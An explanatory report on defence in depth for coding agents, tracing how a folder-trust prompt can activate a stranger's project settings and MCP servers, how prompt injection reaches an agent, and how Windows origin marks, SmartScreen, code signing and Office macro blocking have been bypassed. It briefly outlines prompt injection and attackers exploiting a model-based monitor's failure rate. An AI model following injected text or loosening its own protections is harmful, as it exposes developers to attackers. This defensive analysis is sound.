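# Defence in depth for coding agents: code signing, sandboxing and origin checks behind a user's confirmation

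## A single confirmation and the layers that can stand behind it

Defence in depth means using several protections so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. In computing, it matters a great deal when software from a stranger is about to run. Operating systems and browsers once relied largely on the user to answer yes or no in a dialog. Their makers later added protections that still work when the user gives the wrong answer. Coding agents, programs in which a language model reads a project, edits files and runs commands on a developer's behalf, have brought back the dialog, so their designers also need to protect users who answer wrongly.

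Suppose a developer finds an unfamiliar project online, clones it (copies it and its history to her machine) and starts a coding agent in the new folder. The agent displays a folder-trust prompt, which appears once per folder before an editor or agent acts on the folder's contents. *TrustFall* (2026), a report on such prompts by the security company Adversa AI, gives the wording in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The "yes" option is already highlighted, and she presses Enter.

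### What one yes can authorise

A coding agent works in a loop. The developer gives a task in ordinary language, the model picks a tool (a file search, an edit, a shell command), the surrounding program runs it, and the model reads the result and picks the next one. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this repeated calling of tools. How much of the loop runs without asking the developer again depends on configuration, part of which comes with the project.

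That part consists of project settings, configuration files stored inside a project that therefore come from whoever wrote it. Anthropic's settings documentation of June 2026 recommends them for what a team should share, such as permission rules, extra tools and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points in a session. Where a project's setting differs from the developer's personal one, Claude Code uses the project's, although it merges permission rules instead of replacing them. This is convenient for a team, since a new colleague who clones the repository has the right set-up at once, but it also means that the developer with the unfamiliar project has an agent configured by a stranger.

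A project can define MCP servers, which are helper programs that give an agent extra tools, such as access to a database or an issue tracker. They connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Some servers run remotely, while others start as local processes on the developer's machine, ordinarily with all the rights of her account. In the four command-line agents that Adversa AI tested, a project's servers could start as soon as the developer accepted the trust prompt. Datadog Security Labs later observed repository code running in Codex (OpenAI's agent) and Claude Code after acceptance and before the session's first prompt. Anthropic's MCP documentation of November 2026 describes a separate approval prompt for servers that a project defines. Claude Code also disregards approvals that the project itself supplies, but only until the developer has trusted the folder, so a good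 deal still depends on her answer to the trust prompt.

Her confirmation also lets the agent start reading, which exposes it to prompt injection. This is text that the agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. It can sit in a source file, a web page or the output of a tool, and it doesn't require a configuration file. It is also hard to forbid outright, because agents are useful partly for their ability to take up new instructions as they work. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to summarise one issue on a project site, discovers that it depends on another, and summarises both. In their account, this differs from an attack in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. When she confirms at the start of a session, she can't judge either, because the agent may not encounter the text until an hour later.

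Confirming also shifts responsibility to the developer. Plaskett (2026), in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, written for the security firm NCC Group, reports that vendors treat it as a vulnerability in their product if code runs before the developer has granted trust. If she has accepted a project whose settings launch harmful scripts, they consider that her own risk.

### Why people answer wrongly

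When the question appears, the developer does not yet know enough to answer it correctly. She cloned the project to find out what it contains, and she meant to use the agent to do so. A careful person would first open the configuration files in a plain editor, but a prompt that lists none of the programs about to start gives her little reason to think this is necessary.

The default adds to the problem. All four agents in Adversa AI's comparison preselected the accepting option, so the easiest answer also grants the most permission. People may well also mistake a preselected option for a recommendation.

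Repetition also weakens warnings through habituation, a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) takes this definition from older psychological literature. It explains the effect roughly like this: when a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. At each later showing, the brain unconsciously compares the screen with that model and, if the two are close enough, damps its response and relies on the model. An earlier brain-scan study, *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), found a sharp drop in activity in the visual processing centres after only the second exposure.

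Vance and colleagues tested whether rest restores people's attention to repeated warnings. They first followed participants through a five-day working week with a brain scanner and an eye tracker. Attention partly recovered from one day to the next, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. In a second experiment, people installed apps on their mobile devices over three weeks, and their adherence to the permission warnings fell substantially. In both experiments, the decline was much smaller for warnings that changed their appearance between showings, for instance with a red background or a zoom animation. Varying a trust prompt in this way would be a partial remedy at best, since it draws attention back to a question that the developer still lacks the information to answer.

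The same paper tabulates earlier studies. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, 81 per cent of participants ignored a download warning, and 56 per cent of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents, and 14 per cent noticed the change at once. These percentages need some caution, because Vance and colleagues object that such experiments pack an unrealistic number of warnings into a short session, and browser makers have found in field measurements that most people heeded some warnings.

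A folder-trust prompt appears only once per folder, which should protect it somewhat from habituation, but users see many other prompts too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask the user to approve individual actions as they come up, and they describe a single refactoring task in Claude Code that can raise dozens of these prompts. Sunshine and colleagues (2009), also in the table of older studies, observed people remembering their answers to previous warnings and applying them to new ones, even where the risk had changed. If developers do the same, the habit they form on the frequent, mostly harmless prompts will carry over to the rare one that matters more. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured it. Some products may also be phasing out the frequent prompts.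 According to Anthropic's security documentation of November 2026, Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions now start by default in a mode where a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, though the trust prompt remains.

### Four questions that software can settle without the user

To work even when a user mistakenly confirms an action, a protection must rely on information that doesn't come from the user. Four questions from older systems are worth asking.

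When a browser saves a file, it can attach an origin mark, a label that records the address the file came from (the Windows version is the Mark of the Web). The mark doesn't block anything itself, but other protections use it to set how strict they are. They therefore depend on every program that handled the file in between to keep the mark. If one of those programs drops it, a file from the internet looks like one the user made herself.

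A reputation check automatically looks up whether a file, publisher or address is known to be good, bad or rare. It works well on things other people have already encountered, but less well on new ones, because a new malicious program and a new legitimate one are equally rare on their first day.

A code signature proves cryptographically who signed a piece of software and that the signed part has not changed since. The signer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software does, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify the signer and the contents. Pinning uses the same kind of fingerprint to fix an add-on to one exact, reviewed version. Neither technique shows whether the signer meant well or whether the reviewer looked carefully.

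A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces on what a running program can read, write or connect to. It doesn't depend on judging whether the program is safe, so it can still help when every other judgement has been wrong. It is easy to confuse with a permission prompt about the same boundary. According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code in manual mode asks before its file tools reach outside the folder where it started, but a shell command that the developer approves can still write anywhere her account can unless she turns on the sandbox.

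Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a script on a web page normally comes from an explicit address, that the browser can verify it against the version the site's developer approved, and that further rules limit the data it can reach. The instructions an agent picks up while working have no dependable equivalent. Their source is hard to establish, and they are constrained mostly by the model's training to prioritise some instructions over others, which is not guaranteed to work. Coding agents do have sandboxes for shell commands, as Plaskett describes, though some products leave them off by default. These sandboxes limit the damage a command can do, but the text an agent reads can still influence which command the model chooses next.

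### When layers multiply

Christodorescu and colleagues apply to agents the classic lesson of computer security that hardening one component is valuable but rarely enough. The benefit of adding another layer can be partly calculated. The numbers below are invented to show how.

Suppose 1,000 malicious files reach a group of users, who open 300 of them. A reputation check stops 90 per cent of those, which leaves 30. A sandbox contains 95 per cent of the rest, which leaves 1.5 that do harm. Together the two layers cut the damage by a factor of 200, although neither is especially good.

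If the reputation check runs only on files with an origin mark, and 20 per cent of files lack the mark, then 60 of the 300 opened files skip the check. Of the other 240, 24 get past it. The sandbox contains 95 per cent of these 84 files, so 4.2 do harm. This is worse than before but still tolerable, because the sandbox covers both marked and unmarked files.

Finally, suppose the sandbox, too, switches on only for marked files. The 60 unmarked files then have no protection and do harm. The sandbox also lets through 1.2 of the 24 marked files that got past the check, so 61.2 files do harm in total.

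| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Files opened | Past the check | Do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's decision alone | 300 | no check | 300 |
| Check and sandbox cover every file | 300 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Only the check needs the mark | 300 | 84 | 4.2 |
| Check and sandbox both need the mark | 300 | 84 | 61.2 |

The last two rows have the same check, the same sandbox and the same share of missing marks, but differ by a factor of almost 15. If *m* is the share of files without a mark, the harm in the last row is 300 × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.10 × 0.05]. The first term, *m*, accounts for most of the harm, and no improvement to the check or the sandbox can reduce it. A flawless reputation check would only lower the harm from 61.2 to 60, while halving the share of missing marks would lower it to about 31, so an engineer who looked only at the quality of each layer would spend effort in the wrong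 place.

The failure rates of layers can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, which here means that the sandbox contains the same proportion of the files that slipped past the check as it would of any others. A missing mark can break that condition, and so can a capable attacker, because someone who can prepare a file that passes a reputation check may also know more than most about escaping a sandbox. Using percentages of this kind means treating attacks as random, but attackers choose them deliberately. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point about checks that rely on a language model, noting that a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time leaves 1 per cent for an attacker to exploit.

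In a coding agent, the shared dependency can be the user's answer. Plaskett describes how the makers of these agents guard configuration files against changes during a session, since whoever controls such a file may be able to switch protections off. But a project's settings can contain permission rules from the start. If accepting a trust prompt also activates rules that loosen the later protections, those protections fail in exactly the cases where accepting was a mistake. The calculation is then the same as in the last row, with the wrong answer in place of the missing mark. Settings that no project can override do not have this weakness. In Claude Code, an organisation can install such managed settings outside the project, and they apply whatever the developer answers.

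## Downloaded programs on Windows

Windows runs several of its checks on a new program only if the file carries an origin mark, so it has the same weakness shown in the last two rows of the invented table. Whether a download goes through every check depends on which program saved it, where the file has been since and how the user starts it.

### From the browser to the first launch

A user downloads PuTTY, a free tool for logging in to other computers, and her browser saves two things under one file name. The first is the program. The second is a short text, Zone.Identifier, and this text is the Mark of the Web. It sits in an alternate data stream, a kind of hidden attachment that NTFS, the usual file system on Windows drives, can store alongside a file's ordinary contents. Red Canary, a security company, downloaded PuTTY in this way and printed the stream. With descriptions in place of the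 two addresses, it looks like this:

```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
ReferrerUrl=(the page that linked to the download)
HostUrl=(the address of the file itself)
```

Other programs add other fields. Digital Detective's *Forensic Analysis of the Zone.Identifier Stream* lists one for the server's IP address and one for the app that last wrote the file. The later checks depend most on the ZoneId field, which puts the download in one of five zones.

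| ZoneId | Zone | Does a download normally get a mark? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local machine | No |
| 1 | Local intranet (an organisation's own network) | No |
| 2 | Trusted sites | Yes, with one exception |
| 3 | Internet | Yes |
| 4 | Restricted sites | Yes |

The exception comes from the way Windows chooses the zone number. According to text/plain, the blog of the browser engineer Eric Lawrence, Windows works out one zone for the file's address and another for the page that linked to it, then writes the less trusted of the two. A file from a trusted site therefore counts as an internet file if the user reached it through a link on an ordinary web page. If the browser supplies no linking page, for example because the user typed the address, Windows treats the missing page as the local machine. The marking code ranks the local machine as less trusted than a trusted site, so it chooses the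 local machine zone, and it never marks files from that zone. A file fetched directly from a trusted site therefore gets no mark.

For years the stream held only the zone number, because a hidden web address could reveal private information when someone shared the file. An older mark, which browsers wrote into saved web pages, had already caused such leaks. Lawrence recounts that attackers found they could search Google for these pages and collect the user names and passwords that some of the addresses contained. Microsoft still added addresses to the stream in Windows 10. Red Canary notes that antivirus products can use them to supplement their own reputation lookups.

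When the user double-clicks PuTTY, Windows Explorer passes the file to the Windows shell, the part of the system that opens files and starts programs. The shell reads the mark, finds a 3, and calls SmartScreen and any registered antivirus scanner. It also checks the program's code signature. After these checks, it asks her to confirm, either in an older dialog that names the publisher or, if the program needs administrator rights, in the User Account Control prompt that dims the screen.

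SmartScreen is the reputation check in this sequence. It looks up the program's hash, and its signing certificate if there is one, in a service that Microsoft runs. The user sees a warning if the file is rare or unknown, but nothing if many people have used it without trouble. She can normally click past the warning unless her organisation has removed that option, so part of the decision returns to her, though she now knows that the file is unusual.

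A new version of an established program has a hash that nobody has seen before, but if the publisher signs it with the same certificate as earlier versions, it can benefit from the certificate's reputation. This helps honest developers, but it also makes a well-regarded certificate valuable to attackers.

The mark may not last beyond this first launch. Lawrence found in February 2023 that Windows 11 removes the Zone.Identifier stream once the reputation check is over. The user then doesn't have to confirm the same program at every launch, but nothing prompts the shell to check it again if its reputation later worsens.

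### What a signature proves and how an authority withdraws it

Authenticode is Microsoft's format for code signatures, in use since 1996. To use it, a software company needs a certificate from a certificate authority, a business that verifies the company's identity and attests that the public key belongs to that company. When Windows verifies a signature, it also checks that the certificate leads back to an authority it trusts.

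An Authenticode signature identifies the signer but, like any code signature, doesn't show that the program is harmless. It also doesn't cover what the program fetches later, such as a settings file or an update.

An Authenticode signature doesn't cover every byte of the file. Authenticode normally stores the signature inside the program, and a signature can't be part of the hash it signs, so the hash leaves out the region that holds it. Anything else in that region can be changed without invalidating the signature unless a separate rule protects it.

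When a company loses control of its key or turns out to be a front for criminals, the authority can revoke the certificate. It publishes the certificate's serial number on a revocation list or reports the new status to computers that query it online. If a computer can't reach the authority, its software often accepts the program rather than block one that is probably fine, even though the certificate may have been revoked.

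Certificates expire after a few years at most, but people go on using old programs, so publishers usually have an independent service timestamp their signatures. Windows can then accept a signature after the certificate has expired, because the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Since the signing time determines whether a signature is valid, a revocation needs a starting date. If the authority sets it too late, Windows will still accept malware that the attacker signed before that date. An earlier date catches more of the malware but also invalidates legitimate programs that the company signed in the same period.

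### Smart App Control

SmartScreen checks only the program that the user starts. Most programs then load libraries, which are separate files of shared code (DLLs on Windows), and some also run scripts. A reputable program can therefore pass the check and still load a harmful library.

Smart App Control in Windows 11 covers this second stage. According to text/plain, it evaluates all the code that the Windows loader and script engines load, including libraries and scripts. It also stops the shell from opening some types of file if they carry a mark. When Microsoft introduced it in 2022, Smart App Control first checked with a cloud service whether the code was likely to be safe and, if the service could not determine this, required a valid signature. It had no button for running a blocked program anyway, so it is the only layer here that does not depend on the user's answer.

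The loader checks the code it loads, so this check should apply whether or not a file carries a mark. It resembles the sandbox in the invented table that covered every file. Its drawback is that it blocks unfamiliar unsigned code. That is tolerable for someone who uses a dozen well-known applications, but a software developer runs code that she compiled a minute ago, which nobody has signed and no cloud service has seen. Developers, who start unfamiliar programs most often, are therefore among the people most likely to turn the feature off.

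### The same file from a command line

Suppose the user downloads PuTTY with curl, a command-line tool that comes with Windows 11, and starts it by typing its name in a command shell. Curl doesn't write the mark. A mark would make no difference here anyway, since text/plain notes that marked files trigger no security checks or prompts when a user starts them from cmd.exe or PowerShell, the two standard command shells.

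| How the file arrives | How the user starts it | Origin mark | Shell's reputation check and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Double-click in Explorer | Yes | Yes |
| Browser | Command shell | Yes | No |
| Curl | Double-click in Explorer | No | No |
| Curl | Command shell | No | No |

The file is byte-for-byte identical in all four rows. In each row, an antivirus program that monitors the whole disk still scans the file, Windows still asks before a program gains administrator rights, and Smart App Control still evaluates the code if it is on. Only the checks that respond to a file being new and from the internet disappear.

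The gap exists partly because scripts use command shells to start hundreds of programs, often at night, when nobody is there to answer a dialog. People who type commands were also traditionally assumed to know what they were doing. That assumption is now less reliable, because in pasted-command attacks a web page persuades an ordinary user to run a command for the attacker. Like curl, scripts that call Windows' own networking functions save files without a mark, and any program that downloads files incidentally can do the same. Coding agents work largely through such commands.

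### How files lose their mark

Windows can't add the mark automatically when data arrives from the network, so each browser, mail program or chat client has to do it, either by writing the stream directly or by asking Windows to write it. Text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022), Lawrence's guidance for programmers, recommends asking Windows, because the system then applies the computer's configuration and keeps up with changes in the format. A program that doesn't know where its data came from should declare a generic internet address, so that the file is still treated as coming from the internet.

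Even programs that mark downloads can miss some cases. For a few years, Firefox marked files that users chose to save but not those they chose to open. Lawrence tested a 2010 version of Outlook that marked an attachment when the user double-clicked it or chose "Save As", but not when she dragged it into a folder. He attributes such lapses to the difficulty of knowing where a dragged file will end up. These users did nothing careless and had no way to see that the mark was missing.

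Some settings can also suppress the mark. Administrators can configure Windows not to record zones, and some networks use a proxy script (a file that controls how browsers reach the internet) that makes outside sites count as part of the intranet. Software may also have added sites to the trusted list without notifying the user.

The mark also depends on the disk's file system. FAT32, used on many USB sticks, has no alternate data streams, so Windows drops the mark when it copies a file there, and copying the file back doesn't restore it. Microsoft's *Appendix B* lists NTFS, ReFS and UDF as the Windows file systems that support streams. ReFS, a newer format used mainly on servers, lacked them in its first version.

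Archives have caused more trouble because the browser marks the downloaded ZIP file itself, and the program that unpacks it has to copy the mark to every file inside. If it doesn't, the user has a folder of unmarked programs from the internet. Lawrence found that Windows Explorer and the versions of WinRAR and WinZip that he tried copied the mark correctly. Version 9.2 of the free archive program 7-Zip never copied it, and version 15.14 copied it when the user opened a program from within the archive but not when she extracted the program first. Version 22, released in 2022, added an option to copy the mark.

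Attackers then found a flaw in how 7-Zip copied the mark, CVE-2025-0411. Affected versions handled an ordinary archive correctly but lost the mark when one archive contained another. In September 2024, the security company Trend Micro discovered that attackers were exploiting this against Ukrainian government bodies and companies, and it attributed the campaign to Russian crime groups. The attackers emailed the archives, sometimes from compromised accounts of Ukrainian organisations. The archives contained files disguised as documents that installed SmokeLoader, a program that brings in further malware. The developer of 7-Zip fixed the flaw in version 24.09, released in November 2024, but 7-Zip didn't update itself, so people who never looked for a new version kept the old one.

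The victims still had to open the file, so in one sense their own decision failed first. But the mark exists for situations in which people tend to decide wrongly, such as when a convincing email comes from a colleague's real account.

Users can also remove the mark deliberately, by ticking "Unblock" in the file's Properties window or the equivalent box in the older confirmation prompt. Microsoft advises people to unblock only files from trusted sources, but this relies on the same user judgement that the mark was supposed to back up.

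### When Windows does not ask SmartScreen

A marked file can still run unchecked if the attacker finds a way to open it that bypasses the check. Microsoft has repeatedly fixed such flaws after attackers began using them. STAR Labs' *Windows SmartScreen* (2024), which reproduces Microsoft's advisory data, lists one from February 2024, CVE-2024-21351, as exploited and as requiring user action.

A flaw from February 2026, CVE-2026-21510, shows more clearly how such a bypass arises. The official record, MITRE's *Windows Shell Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026), gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the day it became public. Rapid7 (2026) counted six exploited flaws among Microsoft's February fixes. Three of the flaws fixed that day were already public, and all three bypassed a security feature.

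Dahan (2026) traced the cause for the internet company Akamai in *A Shortcut to Coercion*. In December 2025, APT28, a hacking group also called Fancy Bear, had attacked targets in Ukraine and several EU countries with a specially made shortcut file. The file made Windows load code from the attackers' server as if it were part of the Control Panel. The shell's launch function could request a SmartScreen check, but the code that opened Control Panel items never triggered that request, so SmartScreen never checked the file.

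Microsoft's fix added the missing request, so Windows now checks the item's signature and origin before running it. Dahan shows that the new code still lets the launch proceed if it has no file path to check, to stay compatible with older software. Microsoft also put the whole change behind a switch, its usual way of introducing fixes in stages. Turning the switch off restores the old behaviour.

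The fix also left a smaller vulnerability. Opening a folder that contained this kind of shortcut was enough to make Explorer contact the attackers' server, where it looked for the shortcut's icon. Windows then automatically tried to log in to that server, which gave the attackers a hash derived from the user's password. Attackers can try to crack such a hash or use it to log in elsewhere as the user. The SmartScreen check came at the very end of the launch, but Windows began acting on the shortcut's contents much earlier.

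Microsoft fixed this second flaw, CVE-2026-32202, on 14 April 2026 but didn't say that attackers were using it. According to Help Net Security's *CISA, Microsoft warn of active exploitation of Windows Shell vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026), confirmation came more than two weeks later, so security teams had no official reason to hurry until then.

The next exploited bypass came in October. Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026) describes a flaw in which opening a specially made file switches off the protections the mark normally triggers, including Protected View, Office's restricted mode for marked documents. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable called it the third Windows Shell flaw attackers had exploited that year, and said it was unclear whether it, too, resulted from an incomplete fix. Cybernews' *Microsoft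 fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that CISA gave US federal agencies until 16 October to install the patch. In November, the only flaw Microsoft listed as already exploited was in Outlook, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), so the October bypass was still the latest of its kind.

SmartScreen is still useful despite these cases. Attackers would have no reason to avoid it if it stopped nothing, and Krebs on Security quotes a count of only 217 additions to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities in a year with some 95,000 new ones across all vendors. But Windows has many ways to open a file, some of them decades old, and each has to call the check separately. A better reputation service would have made no difference in the Control Panel case.

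### Valid signatures on harmful programs

Malware can also keep its mark and pass every check because its signature is genuine. Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș (2017) were the first to measure this systematically, in *Certified Malware*. They found signed malware by combining Symantec's records of files on its customers' computers with results from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They then tried to establish how attackers had been able to use each certificate. Broadly, they inferred that someone had stolen or misused a real company's key if the certificate had also been used to sign harmless programs, and that an impostor had probably obtained it from the certificate authority if it had been used only for malware.

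The study found 325 signed malware samples. In 136 of them the signature was malformed, often because someone had copied it from another program. A correct check rejects such a file, but many antivirus products flagged known malware less readily once it carried a copied signature, evidently because they did not verify the signature. The other 189 samples had valid signatures from 111 certificates, most of them apparently compromised. Authorities had revoked only 27 of these certificates. Signatures made with the others could remain valid even after the certificate expired, if they were timestamped.

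The researchers selected certificates that already looked suspicious, so their figures don't measure what share of all malware is signed. Only about a quarter of the certificates they identified as abused had been revoked.

The industry has since made keys harder to steal. In 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and software makers agree on rules, began requiring publishers to keep signing keys in certified hardware. Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* (2025) objects that authorities often accept a signed letter as evidence that a publisher has done so. The larger complaint from its author, who managed Authenticode at Microsoft around 2001, is that attackers no longer need to steal a key.

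His main example is ScreenConnect, a ConnectWise program that lets support staff control a customer's computer remotely. Each installer needs to know which server to connect to. ConnectWise wanted one signed installer to work for all its customers, so it stored the server's address in the signature region, in a field that the signature doesn't cover. Someone could therefore change the address without invalidating the signature. Windows would still report, correctly, that ConnectWise had signed the program, although ConnectWise had no say in who would control the computer.

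Attackers used this against customers of River Financial, a bitcoin company. They set up a fake website offering a "River desktop app", which was actually ScreenConnect configured to connect to the attackers' server. According to Unmitigated Risk, Windows showed no SmartScreen warning because the file benefited from the reputation of ConnectWise's certificate. The program contained no malicious code, but it gave the attackers the same remote access that ScreenConnect gives its legitimate users.

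The same campaign also used Atera's remote-management software. Anyone with an email address could register for a free trial and receive an installer that Atera had customised for the new account and then signed. The signature covered everything in the installer, including the settings, and nobody altered the file afterwards. A stricter signature format would have prevented the ScreenConnect abuse but not the Atera abuse, because Atera itself signed the settings for people it knew nothing about.

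Defenders have few good ways to respond. They can block a file by its hash, but every change to the settings produces a new hash. They can block the certificate, but that also stops legitimate copies that a company's own support staff may rely on. Something similar happened in June 2025, when ConnectWise replaced its signing certificates and customers had to update their installations before the certificate authority revoked the old ones. Defenders can also monitor the program once it is running, but by then the attacker may already control the machine.

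Unmitigated Risk correctly concludes that Authenticode can't reliably distinguish harmless signed software from weaponised installers, but no signature could do that alone. The post's more useful proposals are that whoever decides how a customised installer behaves should sign it, and that publishers should use a separate certificate for each product, so that an authority can revoke one without breaking the publisher's other products. The post also proposes that Windows reject programs with suspiciously large signature regions.

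Microsoft has been reluctant to tighten the rules because old software depends on them. In 2013 it released a stricter signature check to fix CVE-2013-3900, a related flaw that let attackers add code to a signed program without invalidating the signature. The check risked breaking legitimate programs that kept data in the same place, so Microsoft left it off unless an administrator turned it on. It kept that default when it republished the advisory in 2022.

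## Macros in Office documents

Microsoft Office uses the same origin mark as SmartScreen to protect people from macros, which are programs embedded in documents. For years, Office showed a warning when someone opened a marked document containing macros, with a button to run them anyway. In 2022, Microsoft removed the button and began blocking these macros by default. Security companies counted what attackers sent before and after the change.

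### A program inside a document

A macro is a small program stored in a document, usually written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). IT Brew's *After some block and forth, Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022) describes everyday macros that, with one click, unmerge all the merged cells in a spreadsheet or save a workbook with the time in its name. A macro can also download and start malware. Attackers have abused macros almost since the feature was introduced. The Concept macro virus first appeared in 1995, according to SC Media, and another, Melissa, followed in 1999.

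Before 2022, Office opened documents with macros off and displayed a "Security Warning" bar with an "Enable Content" button. Clicking the button ran the macros and made the file a trusted document, so Office ran them without asking the next time. Attackers concentrated on getting that click. According to *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, a study of malicious email by the security company Proofpoint, they typically persuaded recipients that the document was important and that they had to enable macros to view it. A recipient who believed this would probably see the button as a way to open the document rather than as a security decision.

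IT Brew cites two figures from early 2022. The security company Expel found that 82 per cent of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware began with either a macro-enabled Word document or a zipped JavaScript file. Netskope, another security company, found that malicious Office files made up 31 per cent of the malware downloads it blocked. Neither figure isolates macros, but both suggest that letting users enable macros with a button caused a lot of damage.

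Administrators could already stop users from enabling macros in files from the internet by setting a policy that blocked them. But the policy was off by default, and Microsoft offered such policies only in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription. Smaller companies on the business edition had to rely on their employees not to enable the macros.

### Protected View

A document can also do harm without a macro. If the code that reads a file format has a flaw, a specially made file can exploit it as soon as the user opens the file. Microsoft first dealt with this by converting risky files to a newer format inside a sandbox, then converting them back and opening the result. Vikas Malhotra, who worked on the replacement, Protected View, writes in *Protected View in Office 2010* that some files opened slowly this way and that the conversion didn't always preserve the layout. Protected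 View opens the original file read-only and keeps it in a sandbox.

In the 2010 design, two copies of Word run when a user opens a marked document. The host copy has the user's normal rights and draws the window frame, menus and message bar. The other copy reads the document and has far fewer rights. It has to request any file or system setting it needs from the host, which allows or refuses the request. Windows also stops the restricted copy from faking clicks in the host's menus, so the host can treat a click there as the user's.

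Macros don't run in Protected View, and the user can't edit, save or print. She can read the document and copy text from it, which is often all she wants from an attachment. Because she can read an attachment before deciding whether to trust it, Microsoft was able to remove an older dialog that asked for that decision before she opened the file. Malhotra found the decision extremely hard to make without seeing the contents.

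Viewing a document in the sandbox gives the user only limited help in deciding whether to trust it, because a fake invoice looks just as convincing there and the macro's code isn't on the page. Microsoft's *Plan Protected View settings for Office 2010* states that Protected View also hides the details of a document's digital signature, so the user couldn't check who had signed it.

A user leaves the Protected View sandbox by clicking "Enable Editing". Microsoft's *What is Protected View?* explains that this makes the file a trusted document, which won't open in Protected View again. Administrators can prevent users from leaving, for example when a file's structure looks faulty. Otherwise the protection lasts only until the user needs to edit or print something. Before 2022, an attacker with a malicious macro therefore had to get the user to click both "Enable Editing" and "Enable Content".

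### How Office decides whether a macro may run

The 2022 change replaced the second of these buttons. When Office blocks a macro, it now displays a "Security Risk" bar whose only button, "Learn More", opens an article about the danger. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* sets out the checks that come first. Office works through them in this order when a document carries the mark, and stops at the first one that applies:

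| Order | What Office checks | Result if it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file is in a trusted location, a folder exempt from these checks | Macros run |
| 2 | A publisher that this computer already trusts signed the macros | Macros run |
| 3 | An administrator has set a policy on macros | The policy decides |
| 4 | The user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the change | Macros run |
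| 5 | None of the above | Office blocks the macros |

If the document has no mark, Office normally shows the older warning with its "Enable Content" button. It does the same for a file marked as coming from a trusted site, because the new default applies only to the internet zone, as Microsoft explained to a customer.

The second check asks for more than a valid code signature. The publisher's certificate must already be on the computer's list of trusted publishers, so an attacker can't get through by buying a certificate in the name of an unknown company. Once a publisher is on the list, however, Office runs every macro signed with that certificate, and the listing affects other parts of Windows too. The fourth check preserves old mistakes. If someone wrongly enabled a malicious macro in 2021 and still has the file, it can still run. (In editions sold as a one-off purchase, such as Office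 2019, this check comes before the policy, so an administrator's later decision doesn't undo the mistake.)

A user who wants to run a blocked macro has to remove the mark through the file's Properties window and open the document again. An attacker can email these instructions, and some recipients will follow them, but doing so takes several steps that have nothing to do with reading a document.

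The old warning protected users only if they chose not to enable macros. The new bar has no button that runs them, so the block also protects users who click through out of habit or haste. These same problems make repeated confirmation prompts unreliable. The block is less effective when someone persuades the user to unblock the file. An organisation can address this with a policy that allows only macros from trusted publishers, even in unblocked files.

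### The rollout in 2022

Kellie Eickmeyer of Microsoft announced the change on 7 February 2022 in *Helping users stay safe* (2022). Users of the preview version began to receive it on 12 April. In early July, a customer, Vince Hardwick, tried to reproduce the new bar and couldn't. He asked about it under the February announcement, and Angela Robertson of Microsoft replied on 6 July that a rollback had begun "based on feedback received". The Hacker News (2022) quotes her apology for starting the rollback before Microsoft announced it.

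Two days later Microsoft called the rollback temporary and said it would make the block easier to use. The Stack reports that many users had objected to the block because macros are extremely useful and the workarounds were awkward. Security specialists objected to the rollback. Shane Huntley, a threat researcher quoted in TechSpot's *Microsoft reverses Office macro blocking, which raises security concerns*, wrote that blocking macros would do far more against real attacks than all the blog posts his field produced.

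Microsoft resumed the rollout on 20 July with revised instructions. Office Watch's *Inside the Office VBA/Mark of the Web changes* compared the old and new versions and found about a thousand added words, mostly a table of ways to unblock files. It argued that Microsoft could have published them without suspending the protection, which seems right. But one addition shows why the block could be so annoying. If an employee opens a file on her company's server by its IP address, Windows may not recognise the server as internal, and Office then blocks a colleague's macros as if they came from a stranger. With a warning, she could have continued after one click. Errors about a file's origin disrupt work much more when Office blocks macros than when it warns about them, so a block needs better information about origin.

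The main release channel received the block from 27 July, and the slowest business channel received it in January 2023. Microsoft extended the block to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project only in August 2024. The change applies only to Office on Windows, not the Mac, mobile or web versions.

### What attackers sent instead

Proofpoint compared the email campaigns it observed in October 2021 with those in June 2022. A campaign is roughly a batch of related malicious messages, and the company counted only campaigns its researchers had analysed by hand.

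| Attachments in email campaigns | Change from October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Documents with macros | Down about 66% |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts together | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO disk images | Up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts | Up 1,675% |
| HTML files | More than doubled, from a low level |

Container files hold other files. They include archives, such as ZIP and RAR, and disk images, which Windows can open as if they were separate drives. A shortcut (LNK file) looks like an ordinary icon but can start a program the attacker chose.

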